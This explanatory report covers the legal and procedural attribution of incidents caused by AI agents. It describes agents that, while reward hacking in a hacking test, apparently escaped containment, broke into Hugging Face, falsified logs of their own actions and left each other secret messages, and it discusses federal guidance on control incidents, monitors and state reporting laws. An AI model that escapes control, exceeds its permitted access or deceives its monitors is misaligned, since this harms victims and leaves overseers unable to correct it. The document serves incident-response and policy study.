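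The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports of AI incidents. The monitor's entry *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* classes the case as an incident caused by an AI system's "malfunction and unauthorized use". An AI system generated this explanation, and the OECD warns that the monitor does not represent its official views. "Unauthorized use" is misleading because OpenAI was entitled to use its own models, and only the agents' access to Hugging Face was unauthorised. A reader who relied on the entry might look for a person who had misused OpenAI's models.

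NIST staff have also used "malfunction" for this kind of behaviour. In *AI Incident Management*, slides for a May 2026 workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed separating attacks on AI systems ("AI as the object") from harm that AI systems cause through misuse or malfunction ("AI as the subject"). Under malfunction, they listed "reward hacking", which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. The Hugging Face intrusion grew out of reward hacking.

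"Malfunction" is correct in that the agents did not do what OpenAI wanted, but it suggests that something stopped working, when the agents were finding weaknesses and sharing what they learned very effectively. Engineers who read it may look for a bug that may not exist. Another field in the OECD entry has a better description, giving the system's task as "goal-driven organisation". An analyst who has to choose "malfunction" should at least add what the system was trying to achieve.

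### Who could face criminal charges

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, applies to persons, which it defines to include companies and government bodies. A court would almost certainly take the last words of the definition, "legal or other entity", to mean organisations, though a lawyer might argue that they cover software. An AI system has no money for a fine and cannot serve a prison sentence, so prosecutors would have to charge someone else, such as the person who gave the agent its task, the company that ran it, the developer, or an outsider who planted an instruction.

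They would also have to prove what that defendant knew or intended. According to *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Alston & Bird, the Act requires that a defendant acted knowingly or, for some offences, intentionally. Deliberately avoiding the truth can count as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that this requires someone to believe that a fact is probably true and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, so carelessness is not enough.

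The law firm describes three situations, which the software firm with the payroll agent can illustrate:

- **The firm tells the agent to break into the supplier's server.** The agent is a tool and the firm's staff have the necessary intent. The case is much like any other hacking prosecution.
- **The firm tells the agent to get the data "whatever it takes".** Prosecutors might argue that a break-in was foreseeable, particularly if the firm knew that the agent was good at hacking. But foreseeability is usually a test for negligence, and a court could well refuse to treat it as knowledge. Evidence that managers had avoided asking how the agent got its results would help the prosecution more.
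- **Nobody at the firm expected or authorised anything of the kind.** A conviction would be very difficult, even though the agent did what the Act prohibits.

The last situation applies only if there were no earlier warnings. If the agent had broken into a different supplier a month before and the firm had changed nothing, its staff would find it harder to claim surprise. In OpenAI's case, a prosecutor might point to the alert of 27 June about agents behaving unexpectedly in a hacking test, but that alert falls well short of showing that staff knew the agents would break into another company.

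Charging a company would also be difficult, because US courts normally hold a company criminally liable through what its employees did and knew. If no employee knew about the break-in, prosecutors would have to argue that the agent's knowledge was the company's own, and it is very unclear whether a court would accept this. As of 30 July 2026, Alston & Bird knew of no decisions on criminal liability for autonomous hacking by AI agents. An executive order in June directed the Justice Department to give priority to cases of AI-enabled intrusion but created no new offences.

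Victims may do better by suing, because the Act lets them claim damages if their losses are large enough and a civil case has a lower standard of proof. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon objected to an AI-powered browser that logged in to its customers' accounts with the customers' permission. The court granted a preliminary injunction, relying largely on evidence that the access continued after Amazon expressly withdrew its own permission, rather than on whether a person had directed each visit. The injunction was on hold during an appeal when the law firm wrote, so it is only an early sign of how courts may treat such cases. A California law goes further and generally prevents a defendant in a civil case from escaping liability solely because its AI acted autonomously.

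### Who could face sanctions

The Treasury imposes most cyber sanctions under Executive Order 13694, which President Obama signed in 2015 and later presidents amended. The order allows the Treasury to freeze the property of people and entities responsible for serious cyber attacks from abroad. It defines an entity as a partnership, corporation, group or other organisation. An AI system isn't any of these and has no property to freeze.

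The Treasury has come close to sanctioning software. In 2022 it sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service for hiding the origin of cryptocurrency that ran largely on self-executing programs. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Treasury could not block the programs that nobody could change or control, because they were not property, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions the following year. An AI model that a company runs on its own servers is different, because the company owns it and can turn it off. If the Treasury sanctioned the company, it could block the model along with everything else the company owned.

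The Treasury could not impose these sanctions on OpenAI, because an amendment in June 2025 limited them to foreign persons. It might be able to sanction a foreign company whose AI agent attacked American hospitals. The order covers activities with the "purpose or effect" of causing certain kinds of harm, so the Treasury would not always have to show that anyone intended the harm. It also does not have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. It could therefore penalise some foreign operators whom prosecutors could not convict, provided that the threat to the United States was significant.

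### Whether the technical cause needs its own entry

Many lawyers would argue that attribution should always end with a person or company, because only they can pay compensation, change how they run their agents or be deterred by a penalty. If officials name an AI system as the culprit, the company that profits from it has an easy excuse. This worry is realistic because the VERIS rule about contributory errors, applied literally, could remove OpenAI from the record of its own agents' attack. California's legislators evidently had a similar concern.

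This argument is persuasive about who should pay, but less so about what investigators should record. Other companies cannot learn from a company's name which model to watch or what it was trying to do. In the example of two hundred firms whose agents each copied a few files, a list of possible culprits limited to people and companies would hide that all the firms were running the same model.

The technical cause matters even when there is a human culprit. Anthropic gave the attackers behind the espionage campaign it disrupted in 2025 the maximum risk score of 100, although they had used about as many hacking techniques as attackers it considered medium-risk. They stood out because of how they used an AI agent to link the stages of the attack. A record that named only the Chinese state-sponsored group would omit the main reason the campaign was so dangerous.

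Other fields already separate cause from blame. The National Transportation Safety Board determines the probable cause of an air crash, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. An airline can still lose in court, but the investigators can report that a valve failed without deciding who should pay.

Incident records should do the same. For the Hugging Face incident, an analyst would enter OpenAI's models as the cause and OpenAI as the operator. She would also need to record whether anyone had instructed the agents, a distinction already in the October 2026 definition of a control incident. That entry should start as "unknown" and change only after someone other than the operator has checked the agents' instructions and logs.

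## Federal playbooks for incidents involving AI

A playbook is a written procedure for responders that covers what to do during an incident, in what order, and whom to call. CISA wrote its main playbooks in 2021 with human attackers in mind, and its 2025 playbook for AI deals with attacks on AI systems. In October 2026, federal agencies published their first detailed advice on incidents that AI systems cause. They wrote it for the companies that run these systems, and a victim can't apply the advice's main definition if it doesn't know who was running the system that broke in.

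### The 2021 playbooks

In May 2021, a few months after the SolarWinds attack came to light, President Biden ordered a standard set of response procedures for civilian federal agencies. That November, CISA published its *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks*, one for incidents and one for software flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

Under the incident playbook, an agency analyses the incident, contains it, removes the intruder, restores its systems and reviews what happened, keeping CISA informed throughout. During the analysis, responders try to learn how the intruder got in, how it controls the compromised machines, and whether it has left itself a way to get back in. They also compare its methods with ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques that the nonprofit MITRE maintains.

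Most of these steps would work against an AI agent, because they start from traces on the agency's own machines. An agent that logs in with a stolen password leaves a login record, and closing the account shuts it out. Comparing techniques, which analysts do partly to recognise known groups, is less reliable. An agent has probably learned its methods from public accounts of many groups' attacks, so a match with one group would be weak evidence. CISA still asks about techniques, and recently added ATT&CK information to its incident reporting form while a rule on mandatory reporting awaited White House review (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

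The playbook's scope is a bigger problem, because CISA meant it for confirmed malicious activity that is, or might turn out to be, a major incident. It excludes incidents that seem to result only from unintentional behaviour, such as an employee putting a classified file on the wrong network.

Suppose the tax authority asks its own AI agent to reconcile two databases, and the agent finds an administrator's password and uses it to copy tax records to an unprotected server. Nobody acted maliciously, but the agent went looking for a password, so its behaviour was not unintentional in the ordinary sense either. An official would probably start the playbook anyway, because at first she would see only a compromised administrator's account, which the playbook covers. Once she learned the cause, she would have reason to doubt that the playbook still applied, and if she decided it didn't, she might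 stop before checking whether the agent had opened other accounts.

### The 2025 playbook and its two exercises

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (January 2025) describes how companies can voluntarily tell CISA about attacks and weaknesses involving AI, and what CISA will do with the information. CISA wrote it through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with private companies. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the contributors, according to Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* (2025).

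Two tabletop exercises in 2024 shaped the playbook. In June, more than 50 experts from government and industry discussed their response to an imaginary attack involving an AI system at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. In September, a second group worked through an incident in the financial sector at the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI models. Participants in a tabletop exercise discuss what they would do but don't touch real systems. This can reveal coordination problems, such as two organisations each expecting the other to make a phone call, but it can't test whether anyone would recognise the attack.

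The playbook defines an AI cybersecurity incident much as federal law defines any other cyber incident, with the AI system replacing the victim's computer as the target. The definition covers anything that endangers, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of another system that the AI system enables or creates, or of information on either. The dangers that Axios listed at the launch also involve people attacking AI systems, with "bad actors" poisoning models, stealing confidential information or taking control of autonomous agents.

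The definition doesn't mention attackers, so it doesn't exclude an AI system as one. But it would cover an action the AI wasn't instructed to take only by coincidence. If the payroll agent damaged the payroll program it was repairing, one could argue that the program was a system the AI enabled or created. The definition would not apply when the same agent copied records from the supplier's ordinary server, although that is the more serious event. The intrusion at Hugging Face might qualify, but only because Hugging Face hosts AI models. If the same agents had broken into a furniture shop, the playbook would not have covered the incident.

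This was a sensible choice for 2024, when few AI agents could break into computer systems. Part of the playbook's reasoning also applies to the later cases. "There's no single entity that has all the information to manage AI-related risks," Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, told Axios. In July 2026, the victim had the traces of the intrusion and OpenAI had the agents' instructions, so neither could explain the event alone.

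Under this arrangement, Hugging Face could have sent the suspicious server's network name to CISA, which could have asked its partner companies whether any recognised it. There is no public sign that this happened. Hugging Face and OpenAI found each other through direct contact, which was easier because OpenAI was already a customer.

### The AI Action Plan

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration released in July 2025, called for changes to the 2021 playbooks. It asked CISA to add considerations for AI systems and to require each agency's chief information security officer to consult its chief AI officer, its privacy officials and CAISI, the NIST centre that tests AI models. Agencies would then update their own versions. The plan also asked NIST to work with industry so that incident-response standards, and the equipment that response teams carry to a victim's site, would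 account for AI.

The administration wanted to limit the harm to critical services if AI systems failed. This goal went beyond the January playbook because it included failures that involve no attacker.

The consultation requirement would help in the case of the tax authority's agent. The security team would see a compromised administrator's account and look for an intruder. The chief AI officer's staff would be more likely to know that an agent was working on those databases, who had set it up and what it had been asked to do. Without consulting them, the team could spend days looking for a nonexistent hacker.

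CISA does not appear to have published revised playbooks by December 2026, more than sixteen months after the plan. It had lost many staff in the meantime, and it may have changed its practice without announcing it. NIST did more to carry out the plan, holding a workshop in May 2026 and publishing the October guidance, but neither replaces the procedures that civilian agencies follow. The tax authority would still be using playbooks that CISA wrote a year before ChatGPT was released.

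### Guidance on agents in the spring of 2026

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. Six agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand wrote it, including the NSA and the Australian cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC. The FBI was not among them. The guidance covers the risks for organisations that want to connect AI agents to their existing systems, and includes advice that some repetitive tasks may not need an agent.

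The agencies warned that it can be hard to trace why a group of AI agents took a particular action. According to a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, they suggested combining individual agents' logs into one that people can read and that includes the agents' reasoning and tool use. Organisations should also consider in advance which agent records would be available for reporting.

This advice matters more for attribution than anything in the 2021 or 2025 playbooks. An ordinary server log would show that the payroll agent logged in to the supplier's server at 3:12 in the morning. A log of its reasoning might show that it was looking for test data, searched an old folder and tried the password it found there. Investigators need the reasoning log to tell an uninstructed action from an attack. Written reasoning does not always reliably explain what caused an action, so they should also compare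 it with the files the agent had read.

The guidance also describes how a compromised agent with few permissions can influence an agent with many, if the second uses the first's output. The operator's instructions to the agent that did the damage would then show nothing wrong, and investigators would have to trace the problem back through the other agents' logs.

### What speakers at NIST's workshop counted as an incident

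NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents on 14 May 2026, two months before the intrusion at Hugging Face. NIST staff proposed treating AI as the "subject" of some incidents, not just the "object". Other presentations on NIST's website, apparently from the same workshop, made related distinctions.

In-Q-Tel (2026), a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, divided AI incidents into intentional and unintentional ones. Its examples of intentional incidents were attacks on AI models, such as tampering with training data. It listed "unauthorized decisions" as unintentional, along with discrimination and user error. An uninstructed break-in would presumably also count as unintentional, alongside these much milder problems. "Intentional" evidently refers to human intent, since the agents at Hugging Face were certainly trying to get in.

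Google warned that an agent might draw a wrong inference and take the wrong action, or that hidden instructions might get past its security. The federal agencies drew a similar distinction in October, although Google was describing how it handles crises, not proposing a federal category.

The slides also show that it is unsettled who should receive reports. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group whose members develop the most advanced models. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing, a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments, from incident reporting, a formal notice to "a designated government body or authority". Incident reporting in this sense requires that such a body has already been designated.

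### The October 2026 guidance

The three agencies released the voluntary *Key Practices* in October 2026. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes them as the government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments in which companies test AI models. That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others had reported that models escaped from tests and hacked real organisations or websites. Johnson reported that many of the companies' own researchers thought there might have been hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes.

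NIST, NSA and CISA wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Hale (2026) points out in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that the focus is on unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's hacking tests fit this description. The software firm with the payroll agent is a "deployer", an organisation that uses an agent, and the agencies say only that the practices "may also apply" to deployers.

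| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Build organisational and personnel readiness. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Validate and secure the monitors. |
| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and study the evidence. 6. Limit and stop what the agents should not be doing. |
| Recover | 7. Check and tighten containment before restarting the agents. |
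| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly. |

The stages follow NIST's general advice on computer security, and much of the detail is familiar. Companies should give agents access only to what they need, route any internet traffic through a monitored gateway and rehearse their response. Other advice is specific to agents. Companies should limit communication between agents, discard each computing environment after one test, look for places where an agent could copy a model or run it unobserved, and have a way to stop agents quickly.

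Johnson notes that the agencies advise against relying only on AI systems to restrain the models under test. This goes against common practice. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that the leading companies depended almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their tests, because the tests produce more data than people can read. The agencies also want senior executives to hear about the risks and then help decide whether to pause or restart a project. OpenAI had resumed its tests on 7 July, days after finding a compromised internal service.

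### The definition of a control incident

The agencies' main contribution to attribution is a new category, the "SI control incident". The table breaks the definition into parts and applies it to the payroll agent.

| Words of the definition | What they cover | The payroll agent |
|---|---|---|
| "one or more SI agents" | One agent or a whole group | A single agent |
| "significant uninstructed actions" | Serious actions that neither the operator nor an adversary directed | Logging in to the supplier's server and copying records |
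| "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" | Written rules, technical barriers and limits that people took for granted | An implicit rule against using other companies' passwords |
| "imposed by the operator" | The operator's limits, not the victim's | The software firm's limits |
| "to define the intended task scope or to ensure human oversight" | Limits on the job, and on escaping supervision | The job was to make the payroll program pass its tests |
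| "may or may not affect an external party" | Incidents inside the operator's own network as well | The supplier was affected, but did not have to be |

The payroll case qualifies if copying the records was "significant", but the agencies don't give a threshold. They say that severity can depend on the agents' actions and the effect on internal or external systems. They list severity scores as future work and tell each company to set its own in the meantime, so two companies could rate the same incident differently or disagree about whether it was a control incident. In PPD-41, "significant" refers to much greater harm, so the payroll case could easily be significant in the October sense but far too small for the directive.

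Few firms would think to forbid a payroll agent from logging in to a supplier's server, just as few would write this into an accountant's contract. Without the word "implicit", the agent would therefore have broken no rule by logging in. But somebody has to reconstruct an implicit limit afterwards, and the operator is the natural person to ask. An operator that wanted to avoid the label could say that it had left the choice of methods to the agent.

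This means that the fewer limits an operator sets, the fewer its agents can breach. A laboratory with strict rules might record a control incident when an agent reads one forbidden file, while a careless firm that gave its agent every password and no rules could argue that the agent had stayed within its task. The agencies reduce this problem by telling companies to give agents clear instructions about scope, restrictions and rules of engagement. That advice would also help investigators, who could compare what an agent did with limits set before the incident, but careless firms are less likely to follow it. Investigators should assume that every task implicitly forbids breaking the law or getting past another organisation's security, unless the operator can show otherwise.

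Actions count as instructed if an adversary caused them through a hidden instruction or a trigger planted in the model (a "backdoor"). In a footnote, the agencies add that such actions are not "the primary cause" of a control incident, and the word "primary" leaves room for mixed cases. Suppose the payroll agent followed a hidden instruction on a web page to send one file to a stranger, then broke into three more servers that the instruction didn't cover. Sending the file would count as instructed, but the break-ins might still make it a control incident if investigators could tell which acts came from the hidden instruction.

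In another footnote, the agencies distinguish a control incident from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which they define by its target rather than its source. One event can be both, as in the payroll case, which is a control incident at the software firm and a cybersecurity incident at the supplier. A control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include AI agents that move physical machinery, contact outsiders or make payments without authority.

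PPD-41, issued in 2016, covers only cyber incidents. If a trading firm's AI agent made unauthorised payments through an account it was entitled to use, this could be a control incident that PPD-41 does not assign to the FBI or CISA, though other laws might apply.

The agencies also define a control near-miss, an event that did not become an incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one. If a firewall had stopped the payroll agent's login, the supplier would have lost nothing, but the firm should still have treated the attempt as a warning. Near-misses may be the most useful part of the scheme for prevention, but outsiders are less likely to hear about them than about any other event it covers.

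### A looser version from the NSA

NSA (2026) announced the guidance on 20 October and described control incidents as "significant actions with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". This description is easier to remember than the formal definition, but the two differ on which events count as control incidents.

| Case | Formal definition | NSA's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| An agent evades its monitors during a test, with no effect outside the test | Probably a control incident | Probably not, without a real-world impact |
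| An agent follows an instruction that an attacker hid on a web page | Not a control incident | Could be one, because the user did not intend it |
| A criminal uses another company's agent to attack a hospital, as he intended | Depends on whether the operator or an adversary directed it | Not one |

Under the formal definition, investigators would look for the attacker who planted the hidden instruction. Someone who had read only the announcement might call the same event a control incident and focus on why the agent misbehaved. The NSA probably meant to simplify the definition, not change it. The full guidance should prevail, but many people will read only the announcement.

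### Evidence, victims and the government

The company that was running the agent is responsible for collecting and analysing evidence. This is practical because the company has the transcripts and can act within minutes. It also means that the company makes the first finding about the cause, even though it has the largest stake in the result.

Several of the practices would make that finding easier to check. Written limits show what the agent was supposed to do. A monitored gateway can record the agent's internet traffic on a machine the agent does not control. Securing the monitors would matter in a case like OpenAI's, where the agents tampered with logs of their own actions. The agencies also recommend working with independent auditors. Johnson cites critics who complain that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on small research groups such as METR and Redwood Research for this work,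 and who ask why the companies don't hire established incident-response firms.

Both kinds of expertise seem necessary. An incident-response firm knows how to preserve a disk and trace a stolen password, but may never have tried to work out why a model did something. METR and Redwood have the opposite strengths. An auditor of either kind also depends on the operator for access, and hiring a better-known firm would not change that.

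To rule out a backdoor, a company using somebody else's model would need to know how the developer trained it, and the software firm with the payroll agent wouldn't know this. The firm could check its own instructions and what the agent had read, but only the developer could investigate the rest, and even the developer might not find a well-hidden trigger. The definition sets no standard of proof, so it doesn't settle what a company should conclude when it has found no adversary but can't rule one out.

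The guidance's two main provisions for victims are that companies should coordinate with affected parties and set up channels through which outsiders can report a suspected control incident. Such a channel might have shortened the confusion in July if Hugging Face had used it as soon as it found the name of an OpenAI server. The Philadelphia police, who received a false tip from an Anthropic model, would not have used such a channel because they had no reason to contact any AI company.

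The formal text says companies should consult and apply the practices throughout an incident, which suggests they shouldn't wait until their own systems are back in order to contact victims. A company might still think it can wait, because "report" is the last of the five stages and the NSA writes that organisations should be able to "triage, contain, and then report". A victim whose passwords an agent has copied needs to know within hours, even if the operator can't yet explain how it happened.

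The ninth practice is titled "Notify Government". Neither the NSA's announcement nor the accounts by Hale and Johnson name an agency to notify or a deadline, which suggests that the agencies didn't set firm ones. The guidance is voluntary, so any deadline in it would only be a recommendation. Civilian federal agencies, by contrast, must notify CISA within an hour after their security teams identify an incident.

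The agency an operator notifies affects what happens next. CAISSI, the NIST centre, could ask whether other companies were running the same model. CISA could help the victims. The FBI could preserve evidence and check whether a person was behind the attack. An operator that told only CAISSI would reach the people who best understand the model but cannot issue subpoenas. PPD-41 reduces this problem by requiring the first agency that learns of a cyber incident to alert the others quickly. But a laboratory that is unsure whom to notify should send the same notice to CISA and the FBI.

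It should also send the notice before deciding what kind of incident it has. If it first concludes that an outsider planted an instruction, the event no longer counts as a control incident, and the advice on reporting one may seem not to apply. If that conclusion is wrong, the government might never hear about the event.

The FBI did not help write the guidance, and neither the definitions nor the headings of the ten practices mention it, although PPD-41 makes it the agency responsible for attribution. This may be because the guidance's three authors write security standards and advice, while the FBI mainly investigates. The headings assign no agency the job of determining the cause, and the operator analyses the evidence. Guidance for companies could not have given the FBI a new duty, so the bureau keeps whatever role it already had.

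### What a victim can do with the definition

A victim can recognise a control incident only if it knows what limits the operator set and whether anyone directed the agent, and it normally knows neither. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face knew that its intruder was an AI agent but could not have applied the definition, because it did not know that the operator was OpenAI or what OpenAI had told its agents.

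Government investigators would have had the same difficulty, since the evidence that separates a criminal's agent from an uninstructed one is with the operator. Someone therefore has to do much of the attribution first, finding the operator by the ordinary methods of tracing servers, accounts and payments, before anyone can use the October definition to classify the incident.

The definition is still useful, just as the names of some diseases are useful even though doctors can't apply them until laboratory results arrive. Letting victims declare a control incident because an attack looked automated would be worse, since it would wrongly clear criminals who used an agent. Victims can meanwhile record a cybersecurity incident, which doesn't require knowing the source.

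CISA may never connect the two reports. The supplier would report stolen staff records, and the software firm, if it noticed anything, would report an agent that exceeded its task. Both reports would be accurate, but someone would have to recognize that they described the same event. The firm might not know the supplier's name for the server, and the supplier might not know the firm's name for the agent. If both reports included a shared reference, such as the network addresses and times of the connections, CISA could match them. Adding this to a reporting form would be a small change and would help victims more than another definition would.

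### Whether the existing playbooks are enough

In a 3 December opinion article, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argued that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. Ariel Parnes co-founded Mitiga, which sells help with investigating and responding to attacks, so he has a commercial interest in persuading organisations that they are unprepared. He has also seen more victims than most officials who write guidance.

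The complaint is correct that the agencies were writing for operators. Only the eighth of the ten practices is mainly about the people affected, and it too is addressed to the operator. The claim that victims are "dangerously exposed" is harder to accept, because they were not relying on this document. They have CISA's playbooks, NIST's general guide to incident response and, if they can afford them, private investigators.

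Many practitioners would add that responders can do most of their work without knowing what kind of intruder they face. Black Hills Information Security (2026), a company that tests clients' defences, made a similar point in a talk in March, seven months before the guidance. The speaker advised responders to stay calm whether they faced a ransomware group or an attacker using AI, and complained that AI incidents had no concrete definition and attracted a lot of hype. The talk offered advice about temperament more than evidence that the old methods work, and the speaker had in mind an attacker using AI, not an agent acting by itself. The company also sells security services, so both sides have a commercial interest.

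Better evidence comes from Hugging Face, which detected the intruder, shut it out, replaced stolen credentials and called law enforcement before anyone knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. These are the steps in any ordinary playbook, and they worked. The agencies evidently consider the old methods a good foundation, since they built their own practices on them.

One difference for a victim, however, would be speed. Hundreds of AI agents can try other entrances while a responder is closing the first, so a playbook that expects a meeting before each major decision may be too slow. Skilled human groups using automated tools create the same problem, and agencies could deal with it by letting staff disconnect systems without waiting for approval.

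A victim may also be able to ask the operator to stop the attack. A criminal gang won't agree to that, but a laboratory whose agent has escaped will usually want to shut it down, and can do so at the source. For a hospital under attack, that might be the fastest remedy. But the hospital needs to know whom to call, and a list of contacts at a dozen AI companies would be of little use if it can't tell whose agent is attacking.

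CISA could fill this gap without a new law. It could immediately send a victim's technical traces to the companies that run advanced agents and ask each to check whether its agents were responsible. The 2025 partnership already includes several of these companies. A company might not recognise its own agents or might prefer not to answer, and a criminal's agent would not belong to any of them. But even a false lead would do little harm, and the hospital could ask for the attack to stop before identifying its attacker.

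## State laws and bills in Congress on loss of control

The October 2026 guidance recommends that companies tell the government when their AI agents act without instructions, but no federal law specifically requires it. California, New York and Illinois require some of these reports. Unlike most federal documents, their laws use a definition in which an AI system can be the source of the harm. However, the definition covers only very serious incidents, and the laws don't give the offices that receive the reports power to investigate.

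### What the three states require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July, The National Law Review's *Illinois raises the bar for frontier AI governance* reported. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

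All three apply to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for failing to report. The software firm with the payroll agent would not have to report the incident, because it only uses a model. If the agent ran on a frontier model, the model's developer would have to report the incident, but might never hear about it.

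For California, the table uses the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. For New York, it uses the amending bill that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, and for Illinois, a version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before final passage.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
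|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after having good reason to believe that one occurred |
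| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell an "appropriate" authority, such as a law enforcement agency, within 24 hours. The developer must determine which authority is appropriate.

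The reports can be very short. A developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The reporting forms also include a question about whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer doesn't have to describe the instructions the AI system was given or explain how it ruled out an outside attacker, although investigators would need both to attribute the incident.

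Members of the public can also submit reports. Hugging Face could have sent one to California in July, but it would have had to explain why the incident qualified without yet knowing whose model was responsible.

### The definition of a critical safety incident

The three states use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". Two of its four categories depend on the term "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

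The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or engage in "conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.

Legislators thereby avoided the question of whether software can commit a crime. An official only has to ask what crime, if any, the conduct would be if a person had done it. Under this test, the payroll agent's copying of staff records might well be theft, but the harm would be far too small to report.

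| Category of critical safety incident | The Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their alteration or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury" | Does not qualify, because there were no injuries |
| Harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Does not qualify, because the harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
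| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | Does not qualify. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but there were no injuries |
| Deception of the developer that subverts its controls or monitoring and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Uncertain |

The laws don't define "loss of control". That makes little difference as long as the category also requires an injury, which is much easier to establish.

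### Whether the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable

Bailey wrote on 27 July that the intrusion would not have triggered reporting under any of the three laws. New York's and Illinois's laws did not apply because they were not yet in force. Illinois's governor had signed his state's law only five days before the break-in began. But because the three laws share a definition, whether California's law covers the intrusion also indicates whether the other two would cover a similar one after January.

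The deception category applies only if all of its several elements are met. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) found each element uncertain in July. More evidence has come out since.

The model must have used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide anything from OpenAI. Bailey mentions decoy activity during the attack, but that would have deceived Hugging Face, which was not the developer. In August, outside investigators found that the agents had tampered with logs of their own actions. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the agents had also left one another secret messages inside OpenAI's systems. This element is probably met. OpenAI could argue that the agents falsified the logs to fool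 an automatic scorer, and that a scorer is neither a control nor a monitor, but the logs would also have misled anyone using them to monitor the agents.

The deception must also have happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", which means a test designed to bring out the deception itself. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would falsify logs, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the exclusion too broadly when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

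The hardest element to meet is that the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubted that it did, because the intrusion did limited financial harm and fell far short of the mass injury or damage the law describes. But this element concerns risk and doesn't require actual harm. About 700 agents carried out a cyberattack without supervision, which is conduct the law lists. Agents that break into a company to cheat on a test might break into a hospital for an equally trivial reason. The law gives no method for measuring an increase in risk, so a court could reasonably decide either way.

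Bailey's claim was therefore a fair reading of what was public in July, but it now looks too strong. The intrusion clearly falls outside three of the categories because it did too little harm. It might fall within the deception category, depending mainly on how a court interprets "materially increased".

California officials have been firmer. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August, 16 days before the reports on the agents' log tampering, that the hack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. That is true, but it doesn't explain which element of the threshold the hack failed to meet.

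OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July and published its first account on 21 July. A 72-hour deadline would have run until 23 July and a 15-day deadline until 4 August, so neither would have required a report to the state before the public knew. Compulsory reporting would matter more for incidents that a company prefers not to publish.

### Who decides that an incident qualifies

The developer first decides whether it must report an incident. In California, the Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it receives, and the Attorney General can sue a large developer that should have reported an incident and didn't. A court would then decide whether the incident qualified. The other two states have broadly the same arrangement. This is more than most federal documents provide, but it works only if the Attorney General learns about an incident that the developer did not report.

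Arnold and Llerena point out that the definition is circular. A developer often can't tell whether its model was deceptive, or whether the risk has increased, without the investigation that a report is supposed to prompt. They would base reporting on how much the government could learn from an incident, so it would cover unexpected behaviour, advanced hacking ability and safeguard failures even if nobody was harmed. They would also give agencies investigative powers, because officials often don't know what to ask until after a serious event.

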